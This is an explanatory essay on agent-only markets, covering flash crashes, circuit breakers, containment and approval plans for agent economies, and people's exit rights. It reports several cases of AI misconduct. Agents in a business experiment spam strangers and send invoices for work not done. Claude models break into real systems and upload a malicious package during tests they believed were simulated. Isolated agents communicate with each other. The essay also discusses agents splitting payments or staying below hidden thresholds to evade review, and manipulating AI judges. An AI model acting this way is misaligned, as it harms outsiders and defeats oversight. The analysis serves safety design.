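
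### Marketplaces now open

The cryptocurrency exchange OKX launched OKX AI, a marketplace for AI agents, on 30 June 2026. According to The Block's *OKX AI unveils marketplace for agents to find work and get paid* (2026), it has two parts. In the Agent Marketplace, developers list agents and set the prices of their services. In the Task Marketplace, agents post work, choose another agent to do it and pay when they receive the results. Payment is in stablecoins, digital tokens designed to hold a steady value, usually one dollar.

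An agent can hire a contractor and pay for the work without asking its owner about each step. According to Ramesh (2026), in *Crypto Exchange unveils marketplace where AI agents can hire each other*, agents can also build lasting reputations on the marketplace without human involvement. One of the first services, from the security company CertiK, lets an agent check how safe a crypto wallet or token is before a transaction. An owner can limit losses by putting only a small sum in the agent's own wallet.

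It is less clear who is responsible when an agent causes a loss. The Paypers' *OKX launches marketplace for AI agents to transact* reports that OKX's partner GenLayer supplies a system to help agents resolve contractual disputes, while OKX applies the fraud and compliance checks from its exchange. A dispute system can decide whether a contractor did the work, but it doesn't by itself make the contractor's developer pay for a data leak, or compensate an owner whose agent hired the wrong contractor. OKX also says that its exchange does not provide the wallet services and that separate terms apply to them, so the exchange may not cover a customer's loss.

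Most of the numbers in the launch coverage don't measure use of the marketplace. PYMNTS's *OKX Launches Marketplace for AI Agents to Do Business* (2026) mentions 150 million users, but they are customers of OKX as a whole. It also repeats an OKX executive's forecast that commerce by agents could be worth a trillion dollars within five years, and OKX sells the infrastructure for it. Сизов (2026), in *Криптобіржа OKX хоче, щоб агенти зі штучним інтелектом платили один одному*, gives a more relevant figure, reporting that 50 service providers took part in a closed trial before the launch. That figure counts suppliers and doesn't measure how much work other agents bought from them.

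Smaller markets have opened too. *Hagglebee* (Lane, 2026) presents a classified-ads board where AI agents post the ads. It is one of eight sites that Lane built for agents. AAP's press release *DXRG Launches First Onchain Agentic Market* describes a contest in which agents trade new crypto tokens for three weeks. The organisers eliminate the weakest tokens during the contest, and the public can trade the survivor afterwards. People put in money before the contest begins, so they bear its risks even while only agents trade.

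The largest count of actual activity comes from x402, the payment protocol that agents with crypto wallets can use. Ishtiaque (2026), in *Coinbase’s x402 Records 138.5M Transactions*, cites figures from the analysis company Chainalysis showing that Base, one of the networks that carry these payments, had recorded about 138.5 million x402 transactions by the end of September 2026. The count is good evidence that software makes many payments but, like Moltbook's count of registered agents, it doesn't show how many people or firms are behind them. In the marketplace with no checkout page for people, each agent made about 35 transactions on average in the first week.

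Two-sided agent markets are still unusual. Choudary (2026) observes in *Agents* that most agents represent only one side, so a shopper's agent usually deals with a catalogue or an ordinary website rather than a seller's agent. The job site Indeed has tools for both applicants and employers, but it paused automatic applications by its agent after feedback from employers. Professional traders interviewed for *Agentic traders 'a long way off', say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026) expect to keep their jobs for a while, citing the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships. They have a stake in that prediction, but they also know what their clients pay them for.

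### Keeping people and agents apart

The strongest argument for separate markets may be that agents can be a nuisance to people. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven agents each received $300, a computer and an instruction to make as much money as possible. In 72 hours they sent 2,797 spam emails and earned nothing. One agent sent strangers invoices totalling $12,431 for work it hadn't done, and the researchers immediately voided the invoices. A recipient of another agent's spam complained publicly.

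An agent-only market wouldn't have prevented this. The agents targeted strangers because strangers had money, and barring people from a market doesn't confine agents to it. Blocking agents from the places where people trade might help. Gazetteer SF's *Thanks to AI assistants, the internet is starting to look like* (2026) reports that eBay and other online businesses are drafting policies to do this, although some users are finding ways around them.

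Banning agents from markets where people trade could increase demand for agent-only markets, since agents would have fewer other places to trade. It could also leave people with a real choice between trading for themselves and using an agent, unless sellers move their best offers to the agent-only market.

### A test of closure itself

None of these experiments compared an agent-only market with the same market open to people. Project Deal compared strong and weak models, Project Swap compared models and instructions, and Microsoft compared agents' results with calculated benchmarks and left mixed markets for later work. The closure of the New York trading floor in 2020 allows a before-and-after comparison, but machines already dominated that market.

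A good test would start with several hundred people, including some who dislike the idea of using an agent. Researchers would divide them at random into groups that each trade similar goods, then assign each group to one of four markets:

- People trade for themselves.
- People and agents both trade, at a pace people can follow.
- Only agents trade, at the same pace.
- Only agents trade, as fast as they can.

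Comparing the two markets in the middle of the list would show the effect of excluding people, while the effect of speed would show up in a comparison of the two agent-only markets. Without the slower agent-only market, an operator could easily attribute benefits or instability, such as a flash crash, to excluding people when faster trading caused them.

Before trading began, participants would state the most they would pay for each item and the least they would accept for their own items, with a reward for answering honestly. If a buyer would pay up to $30 for a lamp and its owner would accept $10, a sale creates a gain of $20. At a price of $18, the buyer gets $12 of that and the seller gets $8. The price determines how the gain is split but doesn't change its size. So a stronger agent that only haggles better moves money from one person to another, while one that finds deals others would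 have missed can make both sides better off.

The researchers would have to count everyone assigned to a market, including people who refused to use an agent and so bought nothing. They would also need many separate markets, because people in the same market affect one another's results. Sixty-nine people trading together provide a lot of information about individual deals but only one example of a market. Some sellers should have a reason to cheat, and some markets should run long enough for prices to settle or for collusion to develop.

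The most important result would be how well people who use agents do in an open market compared with a closed one. They can already delegate everything in the open market, so closing it would help them only if human traders make their results worse, perhaps by replying slowly or tricking their agents. Project Swap used several trading floors, so a sequel could make this comparison by letting people trade for themselves on some of them.

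## Keeping failures inside the domain

An agent-only market can give people good deals on ordinary days and still fail badly on an unusual one. Agents act faster than people can react, so a failure may spread through the market and beyond it before anyone steps in. How much it affects people outside depends on the domain's permeability and on what the operator has built at the boundary. The best-documented failure of this kind is the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when American share prices fell sharply and recovered in about half an hour.

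### The flash crash

Share prices had been falling all day. At 2.32 p.m. in New York, a fund company, later identified as Waddell & Reed, began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion. An E-mini is a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The company used a program that aimed to sell at a rate of 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume. For an earlier sale of similar size, it had combined manual trading with programs that considered price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts of that sale took more than five hours to sell.

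Selling a fixed share of volume is risky when other programs can inflate the volume. If trading rises from 20,000 contracts a minute to 60,000, a program set to sell 9% of volume speeds up from 1,800 contracts a minute to 5,400, even if there are no new buyers.

Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues (2010), in *The Flash Crash*, used exchange records to identify who was trading. Sixteen high-frequency accounts, which buy and sell very rapidly, accounted for almost a third of the day's volume but rarely held more than 3,000 contracts between them. During the 13 minutes of the fall, investors who were mainly selling that day sold over 80,000 more contracts than they bought. Investors who were mainly buying took only about 50,000 of them. The gap of 30,000 was ten times what the fast traders were normally willing to hold, so they soon sold what they had bought, often to one another. Kirilenko and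 colleagues call this a "hot potato" effect, which raised the volume without moving the contracts to anyone who wanted to keep them.

| New York time | E-mini price | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 2.32.00 p.m. | 1,127.75 | The large sale begins |
| 2.45.27 p.m. | 1,070.00 | The price is down 5.1 per cent |
| 2.45.28 p.m. | 1,056.00 | The exchange pauses trading |
| 2.45.33 p.m. | 1,056.75 | Trading resumes |
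| 3.06.00 p.m. | 1,123.75 | The price is almost back to its starting level |

Most of the fall came in the last three and a half minutes, which left people very little time to work out what was happening. Software at the Chicago exchange automatically stopped E-mini trades for five seconds, as it was set to do whenever the next trade would have moved the price by more than six points. Traders could still place, change or cancel orders during the pause, and the price began to climb rapidly five seconds after it ended.

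The pause didn't protect individual shares, which trade on other exchanges. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, a different paper with the same short title, report that shares in Accenture, a consulting firm, fell from $39.98 at 2.46 p.m. to one cent at 2.49 and were back at $39.51 by 2.50. They reached their lowest price more than three minutes after the futures market had reopened and started to recover. Apple shares briefly traded at almost $100,000 each. The exchanges later cancelled trades at prices 60 per cent or more away from those before the crash, so a sale at half price still stood.

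### What researchers still dispute

Staff at the two federal regulators concerned blamed the large sale, made in an already unsettled market. Kirilenko and colleagues largely agree, and conclude that high-frequency traders did not trigger the crash but made it worse. (Kirilenko worked for one of those regulators.)

Kyle and Obizhaeva (2023), in *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes*, explain how one sale could do this in such a busy market. They argue that people misjudge a sale's size by comparing it with a day's trading. Trading moves faster in busy markets, and a typical large order is a much smaller share of the day's volume, so a sale that looks modest by that measure may be extraordinarily large. They add that selling quickly is likely to magnify the temporary fall in price.

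In 2015 the United States government also blamed the crash on a London trader, Navinder Sarao. It accused him of spoofing, which means trying to move the price by placing orders without intending to trade. Aldrich and colleagues examined every order at intervals of a thousandth of a second and found that orders as far from the current price as Sarao's had little or no effect on later prices. They think it highly unlikely that he caused the crash, although they can't rule out that some program was watching for such orders. Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and fraud in 2016, but his plea didn't settle what effect his orders had.

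Menkveld and Yueshen's paper, also called *The Flash Crash*, offers "suggestive evidence" of a different cause. Traders normally keep the E-mini in line with SPY, a fund that tracks the same index, by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other. In INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash*, Yueshen explains that this trade broke down just before the crash, which cut E-mini sellers off from buyers elsewhere. The fund company sold most of its 75,000 contracts after the breakdown. Yueshen estimates that this cost the company between $98.6 million and $229.8 million, and regards it as a victim of the crash.

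Even the benefit of the five-second pause is uncertain. Aldrich and colleagues found that reports of SPY trades had been arriving later and later. Once the delay reached 90 seconds, the reporting system began labeling them as late, and prices started to recover immediately after. Traders may have come back because they could again tell which prices were current. Aldrich and colleagues call this explanation tentative and accept that the pause may also have been necessary.

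Smaller crashes are common. *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (2012) refers to a set of 18,520, using a definition from the data company Nanex that requires a share to fall by more than 0.8 per cent within 1.5 seconds, in at least ten consecutive downward steps.

If researchers with complete records can't agree on the trigger, an operator can't expect to block every trigger in advance. It needs a way to stop a failure before it knows the cause. In Aldrich and colleagues' simulation, the chance of another crash depends on the ratio of fast traders who use up the available offers to slower investors who trade on what a share is worth. Excluding people could raise that ratio unless some agents take over the slower investors' role.

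### Halts and price bands

American regulators began by approving a rule in June 2010 that halted trading in an individual share for five minutes if its price moved 10 per cent within the previous five, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). Price bands later replaced that rule. Exchanges now refuse trades outside a band around the share's average price over the past five minutes, so a one-cent trade in Accenture would be almost impossible. For most of the day the band is 5 per cent either way for shares in large companies and 10 per cent for most others, with wider bands for very cheap shares. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes.

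Price bands can cause trouble when they pause many shares at once. On 24 August 2015 they triggered 1,278 pauses in 471 shares and funds. Some funds then traded far below the value of their holdings, because the traders who normally close such gaps couldn't price the paused shares. A halt in one part of a market can thus break the kind of link between prices that Menkveld and Yueshen consider important.

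A separate rule covers the whole stock market. It depends on how far the S&P 500 has fallen since the previous day's close:

| Fall | Effect |
|---|---|
| 7% | All trading stops for 15 minutes, if the fall comes before 3.25 p.m. |
| 13% | The same again |
| 20% | Trading stops for the rest of the day |

Market-wide halts existed in 2010, but the index never fell far enough that afternoon to trigger one. At its lowest point it was about 8.6 per cent below the previous close. Today's rule would have stopped trading, but only after most of the fall.

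The rule's main test came in March 2020, during the first weeks of the Covid-19 pandemic. The MWCB Working Group's *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) gives the timing of the four halts:

| Date | Time of halt | S&P 500 at the close |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9.34.13 a.m. | Down 7.6% |
| 12 March | 9.35.44 a.m. | Down 9.5% |
| 16 March | 9.30.01 a.m. | Down 12% |
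| 18 March | 12.56.17 p.m. | Down 5.2% |

The group concluded that the halts appeared to calm the market without doing harm. Its members came from the exchanges and the industry's self-regulator, with trading firms advising them, so they were judging their own rule. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* compares price changes before and after the halts with those in a control group. Prices swung more just after trading resumed, and the gap between buying and selling prices widened. But trading volume rose, and investors bought more of the shares that had fallen furthest, so the paper's overall assessment is favourable.

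Critics fear that a trading halt can make the fall it is meant to stop more likely. As the market nears the threshold for a halt, people who must sell that day rush to sell before it closes, which pushes prices closer to the threshold. Economists call this the magnet effect. In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) modelled the same market with and without a halt. With the halt, prices became much more volatile near the threshold and so were more likely to reach it. They report that market data support the model.

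The World Federation of Exchanges, an industry body, found that traders did the opposite in March 2020 and held back from aggressive trading just before the halts. The two findings may be compatible. If buyers also hold back, each remaining sale moves the price further, so volatility can rise without a rush to sell. March 2020 is also a poor test of the magnet effect, because three of the halts came within six minutes of the opening. 18 March was the only day when investors spent hours watching the market fall towards the threshold.

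China had a much worse experience with trading halts. In January 2016 it introduced a rule that stopped trading for 15 minutes after a 5 per cent fall and for the rest of the day after a 7 per cent fall. Prices fell far enough to trigger both halts on 4 January and again on 7 January, when the market shut within half an hour of opening. The authorities then suspended the rule. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* finds that the halts failed to stabilise prices and delayed the market's adjustment to news. The narrow gap between the thresholds probably made things worse, since anyone still holding shares after the first halt had good reason to fear the second.

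Halting trading when volatility, rather than price, reaches a set level might help. In the model in *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers*, this weakens the magnet effect.

All this evidence comes from markets where people can use the pause. In 15 minutes an investor can read the news, raise cash and decide that shares have become cheap. During the 2010 recovery, investors who meant to hold their contracts bought over 110,000 more than they sold. In an agent-only market those buyers would have to be agents, and if they all run the same model on the same information, they may return from a halt with the same orders. The operator would have to use the pause to change something, for example by asking principals for new instructions or restarting a few agents at a time.

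### A containment plan for agents

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, set out the most detailed plan for containing a market of agents. They worry that many specialised agents working together could match the full range of human abilities before any single system does, possibly without anyone noticing. Their plan would cut the market off from the open internet, the financial system and critical infrastructure, except through channels that the operator defines and monitors.

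Suppose a company's agent in such a market has to find a supplier and place an order. It can get information from the web only through vetted gateways. If it needs customer records, it has to request them through a slow, monitored gateway to the sub-market that handles them, so that a fault in one sub-market doesn't spread directly to the other. Before accepting a job with serious consequences, the agent puts up a deposit. A person then checks the payment before it leaves the market.

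The agent loses its deposit if an independent AI overseer finds that it acted maliciously or negligently. The money goes to whoever it harmed or to an insurance pool. To deter deliberate cheating, the deposit has to be large compared with the gain. If an agent can gain G by cheating, keeps the gain, and has a probability p of losing its deposit D, cheating pays on average unless:

D > G/p

If an agent could gain $1,000 by cheating and has a one-in-five chance of being caught, the deposit must exceed $5,000 to deter it. A deposit does much less to prevent accidents, and it covers the damage only if it is at least as large as the loss. It also depends on an AI judge, which an agent might manipulate. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge this risk for the judges they would use to check completed work.

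The plan's circuit breakers have several levels. If a few agents suddenly started trading much more often, the system could charge them more for each transaction or limit how many requests they make. If the problem spread, the system could pause everything except essential activity. Monitors would watch for volatile prices, one group of agents taking over a resource, and agents creating new tools unusually fast. The market would reopen fully only after the operator had identified the problem and, if necessary, contained it.

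Agents may learn to stay just below a known threshold, for example by spreading a burst of transactions over a few extra seconds. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want the triggers to change and to stay hidden from participants. Secrecy might also weaken the magnet effect, because nobody can rush to trade before a halt without knowing what triggers it. But owners would struggle to tell whether the operator was halting the market fairly, so an outside auditor would need to see the triggers.

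Tomašev and colleagues don't expect any one of these safeguards to be enough, so they want several layers whose weaknesses are largely unrelated. Three independent checks that each miss one in ten failures would together miss one in a thousand. If all three use the same AI model and share its blind spots, they could together miss close to one in ten.

### Approval at the boundary

Any channel the market uses to do useful work outside, such as paying a supplier, sending a message or running a program, could also let a failure out, but a fully sealed market would be useless. Tomašev and colleagues call this conflict the "leakage problem". The operator therefore has to decide which channels to open and how closely to watch them.

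Human approval is the most obvious check, and it can work in a small market. One person could have reviewed all 186 deals in Project Deal's real market in an afternoon. The marketplace with no checkout page for people handled about 4,400 transactions a day in its first week. At a minute each, reviewing a day's transactions would take nine or ten people eight hours. If the marketplace grew a hundredfold, it would need more than 900 reviewers and lose most of its advantage in speed and cost.

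Tomašev and colleagues concede that human approval may break down at high volume, and that a highly capable system might overwhelm or manipulate the reviewers. Even without manipulation, a reviewer who has approved several hundred harmless payments in a row is unlikely to read the next one closely, and often knows only what the agents have reported about it.

The operator could have a person review only large payments. An agent could avoid review by splitting a $10,000 payment into 100 payments of $100, so the limit should apply to the total that one owner's agents pay in a day. A small charge on each interaction, which Tomašev and colleagues also consider, would make splitting more expensive and reduce the number of requests. For actions that people can easily reverse, checking a random sample afterwards may be enough. Reviewers would then have time for actions that nobody can undo, such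 as publishing someone's medical records.

### A currency of their own

In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev and colleagues suggest a separate currency for agents. People could then do some of their checking when this currency is exchanged for ordinary money, rather than on individual trades. Thousands of trades inside the market might lead to only a few exchanges a day, which people could realistically review. If a fault sent prices inside the market to absurd levels, the operator could close the exchange before the damage reached anyone's bank account.

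This works only if people outside don't treat the currency as savings. If they hold a lot of it, a crash makes them poorer whether or not the exchange is open. A limit on withdrawals could also create a magnet effect, as owners rush to exchange their money before the operator stops them. The buffer is strongest when owners keep small balances in the market and can't borrow against them.

Agent marketplaces now seem to be moving away from currencies that insulate them from the outside economy. OKX AI uses stablecoins, which are convenient but remove most of that insulation, because a loss inside the market is immediately a loss in ordinary money. No currency can contain a failure that doesn't involve money, such as a stolen password or a malicious program.

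### Physical exclusion zones

Mine and warehouse operators have much more experience keeping people and automated machines apart. They exclude people mainly so that the machines don't crush them, but they face the same problem of controlling what crosses a boundary.

A mine with driverless haul trucks marks out an autonomous area with signs, gates and banks of earth, and enters the same boundary in the trucks' digital map. Anyone entering needs permission, usually from a control room. Vehicles with drivers carry equipment that broadcasts their position and shows the trucks' planned paths. A truck stops if it detects an obstacle or loses contact with the control system, and people inside the area carry emergency buttons that stop nearby trucks. Rio Tinto runs a control room in Perth, about 1,500 kilometres from its iron ore mines.

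Most of the danger comes from exceptions that let people into the domain. In August 2014, a driverless truck collided with a water cart driven by a person at a mine in Western Australia. The truck had detected the cart and braked, but too late. In its incident report, the state regulator cited poor control of changes to the roads in the trucks' system and the driver not using the display that showed the truck's path. When two driverless trucks collided at low speed at Fortescue's Christmas Creek mine in February 2019, no one was hurt because neither truck had anyone in it.

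In its robotic warehouses, Amazon fences off the floor where robots carry shelves. Workers who went in to pick up fallen items used to mark the squares where they would be working so that the robots would avoid them. Amazon later introduced a vest whose signal makes nearby robots slow down and change route. People still have to go in for some jobs, and OSHA, America's workplace safety regulator, warns that many robot accidents happen during programming, maintenance, testing and adjustment, when people are close to the machines.

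A fence stops only some kinds of harm. In December 2018 a machine at an Amazon warehouse in New Jersey punctured a can of bear repellent, and 24 workers went to hospital. The fumes had spread beyond the robots' area, although the robots had stayed inside it. At Ocado, a British online grocer, a fire that started with one robot destroyed a warehouse in Andover in 2019. Two years later three robots collided and caused a fire at another Ocado site, in Erith, but that fire damaged less than 1 per cent of the grid they ran on.

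These precautions carry over only partly to markets. Few people enter a mine's autonomous area during a shift, so control room staff have time to consider each request properly. A haul truck can't copy itself or send part of its work elsewhere. A truck can usually stop safely, whereas halting a payment system may leave a shop unable to pay its staff. The operator of an agent market therefore has to decide in advance what should happen to half-finished transactions.

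### Sealed environments that weren't sealed

The plans for agent markets assume that the operator knows where the boundary is, but an operator can be mistaken about this. Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The test instructions described the environment as a simulation, but someone had misconfigured it and left it connected to the internet. In one incident, a model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

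In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic judged that the models had also behaved badly. They had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, although Anthropic found no attempt to hide what they were doing. The false belief that the environment was sealed left the testers without protection at the boundary and gave the models a reason to take actions that would have been harmless in an actual simulation.

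We can't estimate how often isolation fails from these four incidents, because Anthropic hasn't said how many tests it ran. The tests involved hacking, so the models were looking for ways into other systems. A shopping agent would have less reason to look for a gap. But the organisation running the tests specialises in AI safety, and an ordinary marketplace is unlikely to configure its systems more carefully. Barriers between agents inside a domain can fail too. In another test, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated communicated with each other.

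A system can work normally even if it has an unintended outside connection, so the operator has to check for one. The operator could block every outside connection except those on a short list, then have a separate team regularly try to reach the internet from inside. It should also avoid telling agents that their actions have no real consequences, because that may be false.

### Before people are shut out

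Before an operator excludes people, it should have to show through tests that its halts work. American exchanges and the industry's self-regulator must take part in at least two tests of market-wide halts a year. While preparing for one in 2019, they found they had different plans for reopening on the day after a 20 per cent fall. The MWCB Working Group reports that they also found a fault in a central data system, which would have rejected the main exchanges' closing prices after such a fall. Both problems had gone unnoticed because no fall that large had happened under the current rule. A test in an agent market would also have to check that a halt also stops work the agents have handed to other agents, and that the market can restart without repeating payments.

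The operator should also be able to put a limit on losses. If money can leave the domain at no more than r dollars a minute, and tests show that the operator can stop it within t minutes, then the most it can lose in one failure is:

r × t

A boundary that lets out $10,000 a minute and closes within five minutes limits the loss to $50,000. Knight Capital, an American trading firm, had no such effective limit on 1 August 2012, when faulty software sent millions of unintended orders. The firm lost over $460 million in about 45 minutes, or roughly $10 million a minute. Its systems had sent staff 97 emails about the fault before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. Most of the share prices didn't move enough to trigger a trading halt, so rules based on prices couldn't have saved the firm.

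*The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (Baxi, 2026) proposes limiting how much each agent can have at stake. Auditors would test how well the agent follows its constraints, resists false information and responds to ethical pressure, and its worst result would determine the limit. The limit would shrink over time unless the agent passed a new audit. Baxi proves that the penalties in an agent's current contracts can never exceed its limit, but the harm could still be greater, because a contract with a $500 penalty could lead to a $50,000 loss. The limit also needs to apply to owners. The average owner on Moltbook had about 88 agents, and could have $44,000 at stake if each agent had a $500 limit.

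Finally, people need to be able to keep essential services going while the domain is down. Many driverless haul trucks still have a cab and a steering wheel, but they are a fallback only if the mine has enough trained drivers. An agent market would similarly need staff who can see what the agents have promised, cancel anything unsafe and complete urgent orders by hand. The operator could test this by switching the agents off for a day, without warning the staff, and counting how many urgent orders still arrive on time.

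## What people must keep: exit rights and a way to reopen

Being able to fill urgent orders by hand helps when a domain breaks down. People also need an exit right they can enforce, so they can leave a domain that works normally but no longer serves them well.

### The parts of an exit right

Suppose someone's agent is arranging a house move in an agent-only market. It has booked a van, sent offers to two storage firms and hired another agent to sell the sofa. The person then decides they don't want to use an agent at all.

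People need a stop command that works in the middle of a task, which Project Deal's participants didn't have. The market has to refuse new commitments from the agent, cancel the offers that nobody has accepted and pass the command to the agent selling the sofa. The van booking is harder to undo, because the van's owner may have turned down other work. Under a fair rule, that booking would stay in force and the customer would be told what it costs to cancel. The market should also announce the withdrawal of the agent's authority to everyone at once, because in many legal systems a deal that an agent makes after losing its authority can still bind the person it acted for if the other side had no way of knowing.

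The owner then needs their money and records back. An operator that takes collateral from agents, as Chaffer proposes, has good reason to hold it while settling disputes, but without a deadline it could keep the owner's money indefinitely by leaving a dispute open. Without the records, the owner can't prove what price a storage firm agreed to. In the European Union, people can already ask for the data they gave a company in a "structured, commonly used and machine-readable format", if the company processes it automatically under a contract or with their consent. That right may not cover what the agent worked out, such as which sellers to avoid.

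People who switch agents must be able to take their instructions, preferences and credentials with them. Reputation is the hardest to move. Chaffer would attach it to each agent through a token that the agent can't transfer, and would tie access to proven reliability. This stops people from buying a good reputation, but a customer who switched agents would have to build a new one. A market could avoid this by also keeping a record for each principal, such as whether they pay on time.

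People must also be able to reach a person who has access to the records, the power to reverse a decision and a deadline for answering. A help line whose staff can only read out what the system has decided doesn't meet this standard. Reviewing decisions on request takes far fewer staff than approving every one in advance. If customers disputed one transaction in a thousand at the marketplace with no checkout page for people, a reviewer would have four or five cases a day.

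Finally, an owner who exits still has to move house, so they need a parallel channel, such as a van firm that takes bookings by telephone. Without this channel, the rest of the exit right is worth little. The channel also protects people who never had an agent.

### Why exit needs somewhere to go

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman explained that people can respond to a declining organisation by leaving (exit) or complaining (voice). When customers leave, managers see revenue fall and learn that something is wrong. Exit puts pressure on managers only if customers have somewhere better to go and the organisation can't afford to lose them.

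Having several providers isn't always enough. Hirschman describes competing firms whose products share a fault. Customers switch from one firm to another looking for something better, but each firm gains about as many as it loses, so none has a reason to fix the fault. This could easily happen with agents built on the same model. Someone whose agent always accepts the first offer might switch providers and find that the new agent does the same.

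Exit can also weaken voice. Hirschman's best-known example is the Nigerian railway, which stayed bad despite competition from lorries. The customers who would have complained most loudly switched to lorries, and the government covered the railway's losses. The same could happen to an agent-only market if its most demanding customers move to a parallel channel and most of its income comes from companies' agents. The market could then get steadily worse for the people who stay. A regulator would learn more by asking people why they left than by checking whether the market is still profitable.

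### How a parallel channel decays

A parallel channel usually has costs that don't fall when people stop using it. As users leave, each remaining user has to pay more or accept worse service, which gives more of them a reason to leave.

Suppose a company closes its website to people but keeps a telephone desk, which costs $1.2 million a year however many people use it. The desk has 100,000 users, who each pay $12 a year. For every dollar the fee rises above $12, another 5,000 people switch to an agent.

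If better agents attract 5,000 users directly, the company has to raise the fee for the rest, and more of them leave. The changes get smaller each year, and the desk eventually settles at 80,000 users who pay $15 each. If agents attract 10,000 users directly, the desk never settles:

| Year | Fee | Users |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $12.00 | 90,000 |
| 2 | $13.33 | 83,300 |
| 3 | $14.40 | 78,000 |
| 4 | $15.38 | 73,100 |
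| 5 | $16.42 | 67,900 |
| 6 | $17.67 | 61,600 |
| 7 | $19.47 | 52,600 |
| 8 | $22.80 | 36,000 |
| 9 | $33.31 | 0 |

Agents directly attracted only a tenth of the users, but every user lost the desk. The decline looks fairly steady for the first six years, so a regulator who waited for a sudden drop would act too late.

A real company could save some money by employing fewer people at the desk, which would slow the decline. But if it cut staff faster than it lost users, callers would wait longer, which could drive them away just as a higher fee does.

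Early support is much cheaper than a rescue. Keeping the fee at $12 for 90,000 users would leave a shortfall of $120,000 a year, or a tenth of the desk's cost. A regulator could make the company cover this as a condition of closing its website. Britain has a similar rule for cash. Since September 2024, its largest banks have had to assess the local effect before closing a branch, and they must keep the branch open until any replacement cash service they found necessary is running.

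### What existing laws protect

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, is the closest thing to a general right to reach a person. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects on them or affects them to a similar degree. This right doesn't apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, the law authorises it or the person has explicitly agreed to it. A company that relies on a contract or consent must still offer people at least "the right to obtain human intervention" and a chance to state their view and contest the decision.

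Courts have looked at what people do in these decisions. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber had used automated means to dismiss drivers for suspected fraud, and that its staff's role was little more than symbolic. That December, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's automated score is itself a decision if a lender relies on it heavily. Penalties can be large. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) connects an €825 million fine on Uber with Article 22.

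The article may soon change. The European Commission proposed loosening it in November 2025, as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, warned that automated decisions could become the default in areas such as employment and credit, with human intervention reduced to a formality. Member states' governments then resisted the change. An explanatory note from April, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), describes a compromise that would keep the prohibition and its limited exemptions, and clarify that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. According to Rijo's *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (2026), the governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, but Parliament didn't have one yet. The existing article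 applies in the meantime.

Article 22 of the GDPR would help someone who was refused a loan or a tenancy in an agent-only market. It probably wouldn't help someone who paid too much for a lamp, because the effect is too small. It also gives people a right to human review after the decision, but no right to deal with a person from the start.

Some laws protect the parallel channel itself by requiring shops to accept cash. No US federal law requires this of private businesses, but some cities and states do. Since November 2020, New York City has barred most shops and restaurants from refusing cash or charging more to customers who use it. They may turn away notes larger than $20, and they needn't take cash if they have a machine that loads it onto a prepaid card without a fee. The city's consumer agency takes complaints and can seek penalties of up to $1,000 for a first violation and $1,500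 for each later one.

In October 2024, Norway strengthened its rule on cash payments. Consumers may pay in cash for purchases of up to 20,000 kroner (about $2,000) wherever a business regularly sells to the public from fixed premises, and the Consumer Authority can penalise businesses that refuse. But the rule exempts vending machines and shops without staff, and New York's law similarly exempts sales by telephone, post or internet. Both laws therefore keep a channel open for people only where a business has staff to serve them. A shop can escape Norway's rule by removing its staff, and a company that closes a domain to people is likely to do that.

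Geneva has the broadest right. In June 2023, more than 94 per cent of voters there approved Article 21A of the canton's constitution, which protects people's "digital integrity". In International IDEA's (2025) English version, this includes protection against misuse of data, security in the digital space, the right to be forgotten and "the right to an offline life". The article also commits the canton to promoting digital inclusion.

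A right to an offline life could require a public office to keep a counter open or accept paper forms, but the article doesn't specify this. Constitutional rights mainly bind public bodies, so this one protects people less in a private market. Roussel (2026), in *The Adoption of the Right to Digital Integrity in the Geneva Constitution*, notes that several other cantons are introducing the right and that its enforcement raises questions. A person who wants to buy a train ticket without a telephone would be better off with a narrow law that names the ticket office, the service it must provide and the fine for closing it.

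### Who may close a domain

The owner of a website can normally decide who may use it. This is reasonable if customers can easily go elsewhere, although existing customers should get notice and their money back. For example, opening a chess site for computers doesn't require a vote. But the owner shouldn't decide alone if the site is the only place to get something people need, because then customers can't refuse.

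A standards body, such as the group that maintains an internet protocol, can in effect close a domain to people, even though it usually has no power to ban them. If it replaces a protocol that people can use through a browser with one that requires an agent, and every company adopts the new version, people without agents lose access. The body could reduce this risk by asking those people to test the new version and by supporting the old one until they have a substitute.

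A regulator can approve a closure within the powers its legislature has given it, as mining regulators do when they require a separate area for driverless trucks. It has to give reasons, which courts can review. But closing public roads to human drivers or ending cash payments would take away something nearly everyone relies on. That decision belongs to a legislature, which voters can remove and which can pay for the substitute, as Congress did when analogue television ended.

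The more a closure affects people outside the domain, the more of them should have a say in it. Tomašev and colleagues expect decisions about permeability to differ by sector, with riskier sectors perhaps having to test agents in a sealed environment first. Deciding sector by sector would also suit closure. A market that trades only computing time between companies might need just its members' consent, while one that can move the price of food needs the consent of a public authority.

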